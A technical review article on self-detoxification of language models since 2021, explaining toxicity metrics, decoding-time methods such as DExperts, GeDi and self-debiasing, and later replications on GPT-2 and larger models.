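# Self-detoxification of language models since 2021: methods that use a model's own toxicity judgements, and their limits

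## What self-detoxification is and how toxicity is measured

Self-detoxification means using a language model's own knowledge of toxicity to reduce its toxic output. Developers usually bring in that knowledge from outside, by retraining the model on cleaned text or running a separate toxicity classifier beside it. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) found that large models could recognise toxic text, including their own, to a considerable degree, and so proposed a method that needed neither. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, used the name "self-detoxification" for a method that also needed no extra corpus or external classifier.

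Toxicity here means rude, disrespectful, hateful, threatening or obscene language. Most studies measure it with the Perspective API, a scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit built for moderators of online comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that somebody would probably leave the conversation over it. In practice, each study counts a text as toxic if its scoring tool marks the text as toxic.

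### How a model comes to write abuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Many of the studies use nucleus sampling, which limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, usually 90%.

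Training pushes these probabilities towards whatever people wrote next in the training text. This objective doesn't distinguish a polite continuation from an insult, and web text contains both. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored the training documents of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, and found 4.3% of them toxic. OpenAI had already filtered the documents with a blocklist of offensive forums on the discussion site Reddit. Even so, at least 4,000 of them had also appeared on a white-nationalist forum that Reddit later banned.

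A few per cent is enough for a model to produce toxic text, because sampling can pick unlikely words as well as likely ones. Each word picked becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next, so one insult can make others more likely. Prompts that aren't abusive can also lead to toxic text. Gehman and colleagues found that several models could produce it after an opening quotation mark or a phrase that breaks off at "full of".

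### The standard test

To measure the problem, Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 English sentence openings. They scored sentences from a large web collection with Perspective and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They then split each sentence in two and used the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. Of these prompts, 21,744 scored as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic.

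Toxic sentences are much more common in this sample than in ordinary web text. Half of the full sentences chosen scored as toxic, but only about a fifth of the prompts did, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the first halves of toxic sentences.

Gehman and colleagues also selected a challenging subset of 1,225 prompts that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation (a score of 0.9) from each of five untreated models. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. Because of how they were selected, any model does badly on them before it is detoxified.

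Perspective, a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, scores each text for toxicity from 0 to 1. The score estimates what share of readers would object to the text, not how severe the abuse is. According to the service's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Researchers usually set the threshold for toxicity at 0.5. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the service the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. It has known biases, however, and tends to react to single words. The service closes after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

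### Four numbers

Because a model's output is random, one continuation per prompt is little evidence of how toxic the model is. Researchers usually sample 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, score them all, and report two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Some papers report the toxic ratio, the share of all outputs that score as toxic.

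An invented example with two prompts and four continuations each shows how far apart these figures can lie.

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new neighbours turned out to be" | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.70 | yes |
| "She opened the letter and" | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 | 0.35 | no |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.70 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.525. Toxicity probability is one prompt out of two, or 0.5. The toxic ratio is one output out of eight, or 12.5%, and the average of the eight scores is 0.20. The first two figures could suggest that the model is toxic about half the time, although seven of its eight outputs are not toxic.

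With 25 samples the effect is larger. If each continuation independently has a chance $q$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is $1-(1-q)^{25}$, which is 22% for $q$ = 1% and 53% for $q$ = 3%. Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.48 for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. If all prompts were equally risky, a toxic ratio of about 2.6% would produce that figure. The real ratio must be somewhat higher, since risky prompts yield several toxic continuations and still count once. The maximum is a sensible measure for a system that answers millions of people, where rare bad outputs will occur, but it does not describe a typical output.

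Toxic ratios can also be high when the prompts are provocative enough. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) tested four small instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. They used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text whose toxicity is mostly implicit, and between 34% and 40% of the outputs scored as toxic. That range is not comparable with GPT-2's 0.48, which is based on different prompts and the maximum over 25 tries.

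Perplexity guards against a cheap way of winning. A model that emitted only harmless gibberish would have excellent toxicity scores, so researchers also check whether the text still resembles language. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 25 means that the text is, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 25 equally likely tokens. Lower values usually indicate more fluent text, although repetitive text also gets low values. Studies measure perplexity in two ways, and the results are not comparable. Most use a larger model, often GPT-2 XL, to score the detoxified model's output. Schick and colleagues instead measured how well their detoxified model predicts a fixed set of Wikipedia articles.

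### Bringing the judgement in from outside

Training-based detoxification changes the model's weights. In domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), developers continue ordinary training on text selected for low toxicity. One common version uses the least toxic 2% of a web collection, as ranked by Perspective. Gehman and colleagues found DAPT among the more effective methods they tried. Developers can also train on human preferences between outputs, or on pairs consisting of a toxic text and its harmless rewrite. Retraining a large model is expensive, and it can also damage performance on other tasks, according to *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The expense need not be repeated for every model, though. For *UniDetox* (2025), researchers distilled a detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL and used it to detoxify three larger models from other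 developers.

Decoding-time methods leave the weights alone and change how the next token is chosen, typically with help from a second model. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on comments that human annotators had labelled, an "anti-expert" on the toxic ones and an "expert" on the rest. At every step they add the difference between the two copies' logits to the logits of the model they want to steer:

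$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

Here $z^{+}$ comes from the expert, $z^{-}$ comes from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. After the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert gives "her" more weight than "his", so the subtraction makes "her" less likely. A list of banned words would not catch this case because neither word is offensive. The expert and anti-expert can be small models and need little training data. About 650 toxic comments were enough for a large reduction in toxicity.

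*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses one small helper model that predicts text under either of two labels, "toxic" or "non-toxic". For each candidate token, the method compares how probable the text would be under each label and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the text is non-toxic. It raises this probability to a power that sets how strongly the method steers the output, then multiplies the result by the main model's probability for that token. GeDi needs two runs of the helper per step, whatever the size of the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to read the text once for every candidate token.

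*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which attaches a very small classifier to the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. Before predicting each token, PPLM works out which change to the stored activations would move the classifier's output in the wanted direction, and makes that change in several small steps. A further term keeps the altered predictions close to the original ones, because without it the text soon degenerates. The method is slow. Krause and colleagues timed PPLM at 3.1 seconds per token on GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.1 seconds for GeDi.

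Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 Large, with non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

PPLM hardly helps here, yet Gehman and colleagues had measured a toxicity probability of only 0.17 for it, against 0.48 for untreated GPT-2. The two teams used different GPT-2 sizes, classifiers and numbers of continuations per prompt. Because PPLM was so slow, Gehman and colleagues sampled 10 continuations per prompt with it and 25 with everything else, and a toxic continuation is less likely to appear among fewer samples. By the formula above, 0.17 over 10 continuations could correspond to as much as 0.37 over 25.

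### Three senses of a model's own judgement

DExperts and GeDi learn what counts as toxic from comments that people have labelled. Self-detoxification replaces some or all of those labels with the model's own judgement, which can mean three rather different things.

One kind of toxicity judgement is the model's answer to a direct question. Schick and colleagues show a model some text, ask whether it contains, for example, a threat, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Instruction-tuned models can be asked more conversationally. In a prompt from *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), the user asks the model to evaluate the toxicity of its previous completion and provide a less toxic one.

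The judgement can also be a difference in the model's predictions. Adding a line such as "The following text contains a threat:" before a prompt tends to make threatening words more likely. Comparing the words' probabilities with and without this line shows which words the model associates with threats, even if it would do badly when asked directly whether a text is threatening.

The judgement can also be a pattern that researchers read from the model's internal activations. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, ran about two million online comments through a model, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and calculated a boundary between the activations for toxic and non-toxic comments. Leong and colleagues combine activations with induced toxicity by giving the model a toxic and a polite instruction and recording how its activations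 differ.

Methods differ in how much of the toxicity judgement is the model's own, so it matters where each one still relies on an external judge. Ko and colleagues need no second model while generating text, but they calculate their boundary from two million comments, all rated by human annotators. Schick and colleagues steer the text without labelled examples, but their descriptions of toxicity are lightly reworded from Perspective's. An instruction-tuned model's verdict may depend heavily on the human feedback used in its training. Researchers also nearly always use an outside scorer to measure success. Leong and colleagues replaced Perspective with their own scorer, but they trained it on about 90,000 examples from RealToxicityPrompts, where the toxicity scores are Perspective's.

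## The 2021 starting point: self-diagnosis and self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues call their Yes/No question self-diagnosis. Their second technique, self-debiasing, makes words less likely if the model associates them with an unwanted attribute, such as being threatening.

### Asking the model about a text

The self-diagnosis prompt starts with the text in quotation marks, for example "I'm going to hunt you down!". The next line reads "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and the last line consists of the word "Answer:". The model then predicts what comes next. A base model might continue with almost anything, so Schick and colleagues look at only two of the possible words. For a text $x$ and an attribute $y$ they compute

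$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02, the result is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75, even though 92% of the probability went to other words.

They tested self-diagnosis on six attributes that Perspective scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring GPT-2 outputs that come with RealToxicityPrompts. A text counted as having the attribute if its Perspective score was above 0.5. They used another 2,000 examples to choose the cut-off above which the model's own answer counted as a yes.

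That cut-off brings in some outside judgement. It matters because a model may tend to answer "Yes" whatever the text. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, applied the same formula to social bias and found that the instruction-tuned Llama2-7B-Chat flagged over 90% of unbiased content as biased.

Accuracy rose steeply with model size. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and its answers had a correlation of 0.51 with Perspective's scores. T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, reached 87.3% accuracy and a correlation of 0.74. But T5 was classifying text generated by GPT-2, so its result shows that a large model can detect toxicity in another model's text.

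The test was also fairly easy because it left out texts with mid-range Perspective scores, which are the hardest to classify. Leaving them out also tends to raise the correlation. Schick and colleagues point out that GPT2-XL's correlation with Perspective on toxicity, 0.64, is close to the 0.65 that Gehman and colleagues measured between Perspective and human annotators. But the 0.65 comes from a small sample of other texts, and a model that agrees with Perspective may not agree with people.

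Later tests of GPT-2 gave weaker results. Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023), in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, repeated the experiment with GPT2-XL and got an average accuracy of about 65% and a correlation of about 0.33 on the same six attributes. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, found that GPT-2 Large performed close to random guessing on human-labelled social media posts.

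Schick and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt. Neither using "true" and "false" as the two answers nor most substitutions in the question made much difference. Removing the quotation marks lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because they mark what "the above text" refers to. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced accuracy for almost every model.

Accuracy also depended on how the question described the attribute. When it mentioned only "toxic language", with no definition, the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. GPT2-XL performed about equally with all the descriptions. Both T5 models did best with Perspective's definition, either in the original wording or slightly shortened. Since the labels also came from Perspective, some of the T5 models' accuracy may come from having that definition in the prompt.

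### Lowering the probability of toxic words

Self-diagnosis needs a finished text. A developer could generate many texts and throw away those the model diagnoses as toxic, but this wastes computation, and it fails if the model keeps producing toxic text. Self-debiasing therefore works on each word as the model writes.

At every step, a program runs the model on the prompt as it stands and again with a prefix in front, such as "The following text contains a threat:". For each word $w$, the program computes the difference between the two probabilities:

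$$\Delta(w) = P(w \mid \text{prompt}) - P(w \mid \text{prefix} + \text{prompt})$$

A negative difference means that the prefix made the word more likely. The program then multiplies the word's ordinary probability by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\tilde{P}(w) \propto \alpha(w)\,P(w \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad \alpha(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ \max(0.01,\; e^{\lambda \Delta(w)}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

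The symbol $\propto$ means that the program rescales the results to sum to one. The decay constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the penalty grows. After choosing a word, the program adds it to both versions of the text and repeats the comparison.

Schick and colleagues reduced the probability of penalised words gradually rather than simply setting it to zero, because perplexity becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a word that actually comes next. They added the floor of 0.01 because the exponential was sometimes so small that the computer rounded the resulting probability to zero.

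An invented example shows how the rule treats three words.

| Word | Without prefix | With prefix | Difference | Factor at λ = 10 | Factor at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word that the prefix favours | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.01 (floor) |
| Rare word that the prefix favours | 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.009 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Word that the prefix makes less likely | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 1 | 1 |

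At $\lambda$ = 10, the common word's probability falls from 0.20 to about 0.09 before rescaling. At $\lambda$ = 100, the exponential is only 0.0003, so the floor applies and the probability falls to 0.002. The prefix makes the rare word ten times as likely, which suggests a much stronger association with toxicity. Yet at $\lambda$ = 10 the rare word loses only 9% of its probability, because the rule uses differences between probabilities rather than ratios. DExperts adds differences between logits, which has the same effect as multiplying by a ratio of probabilities, so a tenfold change counts as much for a rare word as for a common one.

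Schick and colleagues generated text with beam search, which extends only the few most probable continuations at each step. A word with a probability of 0.001 is seldom kept, so it matters little if the penalty on rare words is weak. It matters more if a program samples words at random, because the small probabilities of many toxic words can add up to a noticeable risk.

To target several attributes at once, the program runs the model with one prefix per attribute and applies the largest resulting penalty.

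The self-debiasing algorithm only compares next-word probabilities and doesn't use the Yes/No verdict from self-diagnosis. Schick and colleagues nonetheless present self-diagnosis as necessary for self-debiasing, on the grounds that a model must be able to detect unwanted text to avoid it.

Comparing probabilities may also be a better way to detect toxicity. Wang and Chang compared the probability GPT-2 Large assigned to a post after a request for toxic text with the probability it assigned after a request for non-toxic text. With a few unlabelled posts added as examples, this comparison identified toxic posts slightly better than the Yes/No question did on all three of their datasets. It scored 0.57 to 0.60, while the question scored 0.50 to 0.55 and random guessing would score 0.50.

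### Results for GPT2-XL

Schick and colleagues measured the effect on toxic continuations only for GPT2-XL. They used the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts, applied all six prefixes together, and generated one 20-token continuation per prompt. The percentages below are the shares of these continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more, so they are not comparable with toxicity probabilities based on the worst of 25 samples.

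| Version of GPT2-XL | Toxicity | Threat | Average of six attributes | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 61.1% | 16.2% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 11.3% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 6.7% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Keywords as prefixes, λ = 100 | 36.9% | 8.9% | 22.3% | 19.5 |
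| Word filter | 44.5% | 15.4% | 27.2% | not reported |
| Word filter and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5% | 11.7% | 22.2% | not reported |

The mildest setting removed about a quarter of the unwanted output with almost no increase in perplexity. The strongest setting removed more than half but raised perplexity from 17.5 to 21.4.

The word filter, which blocks 403 words, did about as well on average as the mildest setting. It barely reduced threats, presumably because a threat can consist entirely of ordinary words, whereas self-debiasing at $\lambda$ = 10 cut them by 30%. At these settings, the two methods worked better together than either alone, and self-debiasing also added to the effect of DAPT.

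In the keyword version, Schick and colleagues replaced the descriptions with single terms such as "rude", "racist" and "violent". Even at $\lambda$ = 100, this gave slightly more unwanted output and slightly higher perplexity than the full descriptions at $\lambda$ = 50. They conclude that GPT2-XL uses the longer descriptions.

Self-debiasing failed on some prompts. One quotes a man in the middle of threatening a woman, and GPT2-XL continues it by repeating "I'm going to kill you". Self-debiasing at $\lambda$ = 10 left that continuation unchanged. A likely reason is that the prefix can hardly raise the probability of a threat that the prompt already makes very likely, so the penalty is weak. Suppose the next word of a threat has a probability of 0.95 without the prefix and 0.97 with it, a difference of −0.02. If the rule penalizes no other word, this word still has a probability of 0.94 after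 rescaling at $\lambda$ = 10, and of 0.72 at $\lambda$ = 100.

Because Perspective makes mistakes, Schick and colleagues also collected human judgements. They picked 100 prompts at random from the challenging subset, and three crowdworkers judged each continuation from the untreated model and the version with $\lambda$ = 100.

| Measure | Untreated | Self-debiasing, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, according to Perspective | 69.0% | 31.0% |
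| Toxic, according to crowdworkers | 39.0% | 19.7% |
| Average of six attributes, Perspective | 43.8% | 19.7% |
| Average of six attributes, crowdworkers | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Fluent, according to crowdworkers | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Coherent, according to crowdworkers | 86.3% | 91.0% |

The crowdworkers saw much less toxicity than Perspective did, so the measured drop was 19 percentage points by their ratings and 38 by Perspective's. The relative drops were similar, at 49% and 55%. This is good evidence that the method does more than exploit quirks in Perspective's scoring, although it comes from only 100 prompts and the crowdworkers agreed with one another only moderately.

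They also found the treated text slightly more fluent and coherent, even though perplexity was worse. This is possible because perplexity rises when a model gives a low probability to the exact word in a Wikipedia article, whereas a reader accepts any word that makes sense.

Another experiment tested for stereotypes instead of toxicity, using models that fill in missing words. Each test item was a pair of nearly identical sentences, and the score was how often the model preferred the more stereotypical one, so an unbiased model would score 50%. Self-debiasing brought Facebook's RoBERTa from 65.5% to 58.8% and Google's BERT-base from 60.5% to 56.8%. Schick and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa improved more because it was trained on more biased text and so could recognise bias better. If so, cleaning the training data would remove some of the knowledge that self-debiasing relies on. But RoBERTa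 also started with more bias. Measured by distance from 50%, self-debiasing removed 43% of the bias in RoBERTa and 35% in BERT-base, a smaller gap than in the raw scores.

### Why the prefix induces toxicity

Schick and colleagues give several reasons for inducing toxic text and then subtracting it, instead of asking the model for clean text.

For many attributes, a direct request needs a negation, such as "The following text does not contain a threat", and language models handled negation badly. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) found that BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Newer models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with questions such as "What is not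 the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time. This is less of a problem for requests to avoid toxicity in general, since a prompt can ask for polite language without negation.

Naming an attribute can also steer a text towards it. After reading "The following text is not racist", people expect a sentence related to racism. Schick and colleagues argue that a language model's predictions shift in the same way, so a direct request would change the probability of every word.

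Experiments with forbidden words partially support this argument. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a particular word. In 27% of the cases where the model used the word anyway, the instruction had raised the word's probability. In most failures, the instruction lowered the probability, but not enough to prevent the word.

Self-debiasing avoids a general shift because it scales down only the words that the prefix makes more likely. The many other words keep a factor of 1, so the ratio between the probabilities of any two of them stays the same. The indirect approach also makes it easy to target several attributes, because the program can compare one prefix at a time.

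### Limits of the method

The protection for harmless words covers only those that none of the prefixes makes more likely. Any change to a prompt moves many probabilities slightly, in both directions. At $\lambda$ = 100, a harmless word whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.31 has its original probability multiplied by 0.37, a loss of almost two-thirds before rescaling. With six prefixes, each word has six chances of being penalised this way.

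Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm often suppresses harmless words, and they link this to the higher perplexity at large values of $\lambda$. This suppression also makes the gains harder to explain. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) found in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* that toxicity fell even with a prefix that described the text as polite, though by less than with the original prefix.

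The method is also greedy, meaning it chooses each word using only the text written so far. "Kill" may look like part of a threat until "some time before the train" follows it. Beam search helps a little because it keeps several continuations open.

Each attribute adds another input for the model to process at every step, so six attributes require seven inputs instead of one. Covering a long list of unwanted behaviours takes proportionally more computation.

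At the strongest setting, 29.5% of continuations on the challenging subset still scored as toxic. Schick and colleagues say that self-debiasing can only make toxic output less likely and should not be the sole safeguard in a real application.

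## How self-debiasing fared on other models and in other hands

Later teams found that self-debiasing reduces GPT-2's toxic output, often by about half at strong settings. But part of that reduction occurs even when the prefix doesn't describe toxicity, and the method largely failed when one team tried it on a model more than a hundred times larger.

### Repeating the experiment on GPT-2

Leong and colleagues ran self-debiasing on GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) as a comparison for their own method. They took 7,785 non-toxic and 2,122 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and drew 25 continuations of each prompt by nucleus sampling. They scored toxicity with their own classifier and measured the perplexity of the output with GPT2-XL.

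| GPT2-Large | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.457 | 38.2% | 11.3 | 0.759 | 84.2% | 11.9 |
| λ = 10 | 0.424 | 32.3% | 13.2 | 0.723 | 80.6% | 14.2 |
| λ = 50 | 0.373 | 23.1% | 18.1 | 0.649 | 69.8% | 19.9 |
| λ = 100 | 0.355 | 20.3% | 21.1 | 0.623 | 65.5% | 23.3 |

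At $\lambda$ = 100, expected maximum toxicity fell by 22% on non-toxic prompts and 18% on toxic ones, while perplexity nearly doubled. This looks much weaker than the 2021 result, in which the share of toxic continuations fell from 61.1% to 29.5%.

Much of the gap could come from how toxicity was measured. Schick and colleagues scored one continuation per prompt, whereas Leong and colleagues scored the most toxic of 25. If all prompts were equally risky, a fall in toxicity probability from 84.2% to 65.5% would mean that the share of single continuations that are toxic fell from 7.1% to 4.2%, or by 41%. The same calculation for non-toxic prompts gives a fall from 1.9% to 0.9%, or 53%, about the same as in 2021. These figures are rough because real prompts differ in risk, but they show how taking the maximum over many samples can hide a large improvement in the typical output.

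Model size probably explains little. Morabito and colleagues also used GPT2-Large, but with the original six prefixes and the challenging subset. At $\lambda$ = 100, the share of toxic continuations fell from 51.9% to 24.4%, a relative drop of 53%, compared with 52% for the larger GPT2-XL in 2021.

Two other changes may have weakened the method in Leong and colleagues' run. They sampled words at random instead of using beam search, which can select rare toxic words that self-debiasing penalises only lightly. They also used a single negative prefix, taken from their own method, so any toxic word it didn't flag went unpenalised. Because they made both changes at once, the results don't show how much each one mattered.

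The perplexity figures are not comparable with those from 2021, which were measured on Wikipedia text. Sampling may also have contributed to the rise in perplexity. When the penalty lowers the probability of common words, including harmless ones, unlikely words get a larger share and the program picks them more often.

Ko and colleagues got a better result with the same model. Even on the challenging subset of prompts, self-debiasing reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.380 at a perplexity of about 15. The output was less toxic and more fluent than at Leong and colleagues' strongest setting.

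Differences in scoring may account for part of this. For untreated GPT2-Large on non-toxic prompts, Ko and colleagues report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.327, Leong and colleagues 0.457, and Liu and colleagues 0.527. Ko and colleagues used Perspective, which changes over time, so scores from two papers that use it may not be comparable. Comparisons within one paper are safer. In Ko and colleagues' test, their method, which steers by the model's internal activations, reached 0.267 at a similar perplexity.

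### Does the description of toxicity matter?

Morabito and colleagues tested whether self-debiasing works for the reason its inventors gave. If GPT-2 uses the description in the prefix, describing polite text should make the output more toxic, because the algorithm would suppress polite words. They also tried replacing the description with random letters, and replacing the whole prefix with a single space.

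| Prefixes used with GPT2-Large, λ = 100 | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| Untreated | 51.9% |
| Original descriptions | 24.4% |
| Opposite descriptions, such as "polite, respectful" | 31.7% |
| Random letters | 37.9% |
| A single space | 45.2% |

The opposite descriptions produced almost three-quarters of the original reduction, and random letters produced half. So the content of the description helps, but much of the effect doesn't depend on it.

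The effect may come from the choice of prompts. Models usually produce toxic continuations of prompts in the challenging subset, so almost any disturbance may make the output milder. The wording of the prefixes could also contribute, since even the random-letter ones began with "The following text contains", which sounds like the start of a content warning.

GPT-2 may also be too weak to tell the two kinds of description apart. Morabito and colleagues tried plain instructions on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Asking for polite text lowered the share of toxic continuations from 31.2% to 19.8%, and asking for rude text raised it to 81.8%. GPT-2 failed the reversal test with the same instructions. A more capable model might therefore pass it with self-debiasing too. Morabito and colleagues considered running self-debiasing on GPT-3 but had no access to its full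 next-word probabilities, which the algorithm needs.

### Insults, political bias and stereotypes

Kumar and colleagues repeated the 2021 experiment on GPT2-XL with $\lambda$ = 50 and a beam search that kept three continuations. Average scores across the original six attributes fell by 50%, close to the 47% fall in the share of continuations with each attribute in Schick and colleagues' figures at the same $\lambda$. Kumar and colleagues then added insults, scored by Perspective, and political bias, scored by a service from the news site The Bipartisan Press. The table lists these results alongside GPT2-XL's accuracy in detecting each attribute through self-diagnosis.

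| Attribute | Self-diagnosis accuracy | Fall in average score after self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 72% | 27% |
| Toxicity | 68% | 43% |
| Severe toxicity | 67% | 63% |
| Sexually explicit | 67% | 41% |
| Profanity | 66% | 47% |
| Political bias | 63% | 21% |
| Threat | 62% | 54% |
| Identity attack | 61% | 53% |

GPT2-XL was best at detecting insults, but self-debiasing reduced them less than any other attribute except political bias. The model was worst at detecting identity attacks, yet their average score fell by more than half. This is some evidence against Schick and colleagues' view that self-debiasing depends on self-diagnosis. A model's ability to detect an attribute does not seem to predict how well self-debiasing will reduce it, though eight attributes are too few to be sure and some of the starting scores were low.

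Kumar and colleagues attribute the weak results to the algorithm handling one word at a time. Self-debiasing made "Trump" much rarer in the politically biased continuations, for example, but in one case "the president" replaced it and the sentence scored as more biased than before. In another case, the self-debiased continuation of an insulting prompt about feminists contained no swearing and its insult score fell by 69%, but Kumar and colleagues still found it offensive. They conclude that the method censors explicit language but does not effectively prevent subtler bias.

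Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, were more positive. They compared five methods for reducing social bias in the smallest GPT-2 and in three models that fill in missing words. One of their tests, StereoSet, also compares stereotypical sentences with their opposites, and 50% is again the ideal score. Self-debiasing was the only method that lowered the scores of both GPT-2 and BERT for gender, race and religion, but the improvements were small, at 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points.

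Self-debiasing had mild side effects on GPT-2. When used against gender bias, it lowered the model's stereotype score from 62.7% to 60.8% and raised its perplexity from 30.2 to 31.9. A rival method that removes a "gender direction" from the model's representations lowered the score to 56.1%, but more than doubled perplexity to 65.5. Meade and colleagues point out that a model that chose sentences at random would get a perfect 50%, so a better stereotype score may only mean that the model has become worse at language. They also note that self-debiasing doesn't change the model's internal representations, so it can't help when developers adapt a model for other tasks such as classifying text.

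The smallest GPT-2 had done no better than chance at self-diagnosis in 2021. It still improved slightly here, though on stereotypes rather than toxicity, and this fits the pattern in Kumar and colleagues' results.

### A model with 175 billion parameters

In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) measured toxicity and bias in five families of models but tested remedies on only two models, GPT2-XL and BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter conversational model from Meta. The figures below show the share of continuations that were toxic for the first four prompt sets, and the share that were negative about a demographic group for the last two. The team used only non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

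| Prompt set | GPT2-XL, untreated | GPT2-XL, self-debiasing | BlenderBot 3, untreated | BlenderBot 3, self-debiasing | BlenderBot 3, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66% | 0.59% | 2.18% | 2.82% | 1.66% |
| BOLD | 0.35% | 0.10% | 0.57% | 1.60% | 0.40% |
| ToxiGen | 11.9% | 6.3% | 19.3% | 17.9% | 17.7% |
| AdvPromptSet | 17.7% | 10.4% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 21.3% |
| Regard | 25.1% | 18.5% | 34.6% | 33.1% | 20.0% |
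| HolisticBiasR | 18.5% | 13.9% | 29.7% | 33.0% | 19.5% |

On GPT2-XL, self-debiasing lowered every figure, by 46% on average, and human raters also saw fewer negative descriptions and more coherent text. On BlenderBot 3, it helped slightly on three prompt sets and made results worse on the other three. Putting a written instruction in front of the prompt worked better for BlenderBot 3 on all six sets, with an average reduction of 28%. On GPT2-XL, however, the instruction raised toxicity on all four toxicity sets.

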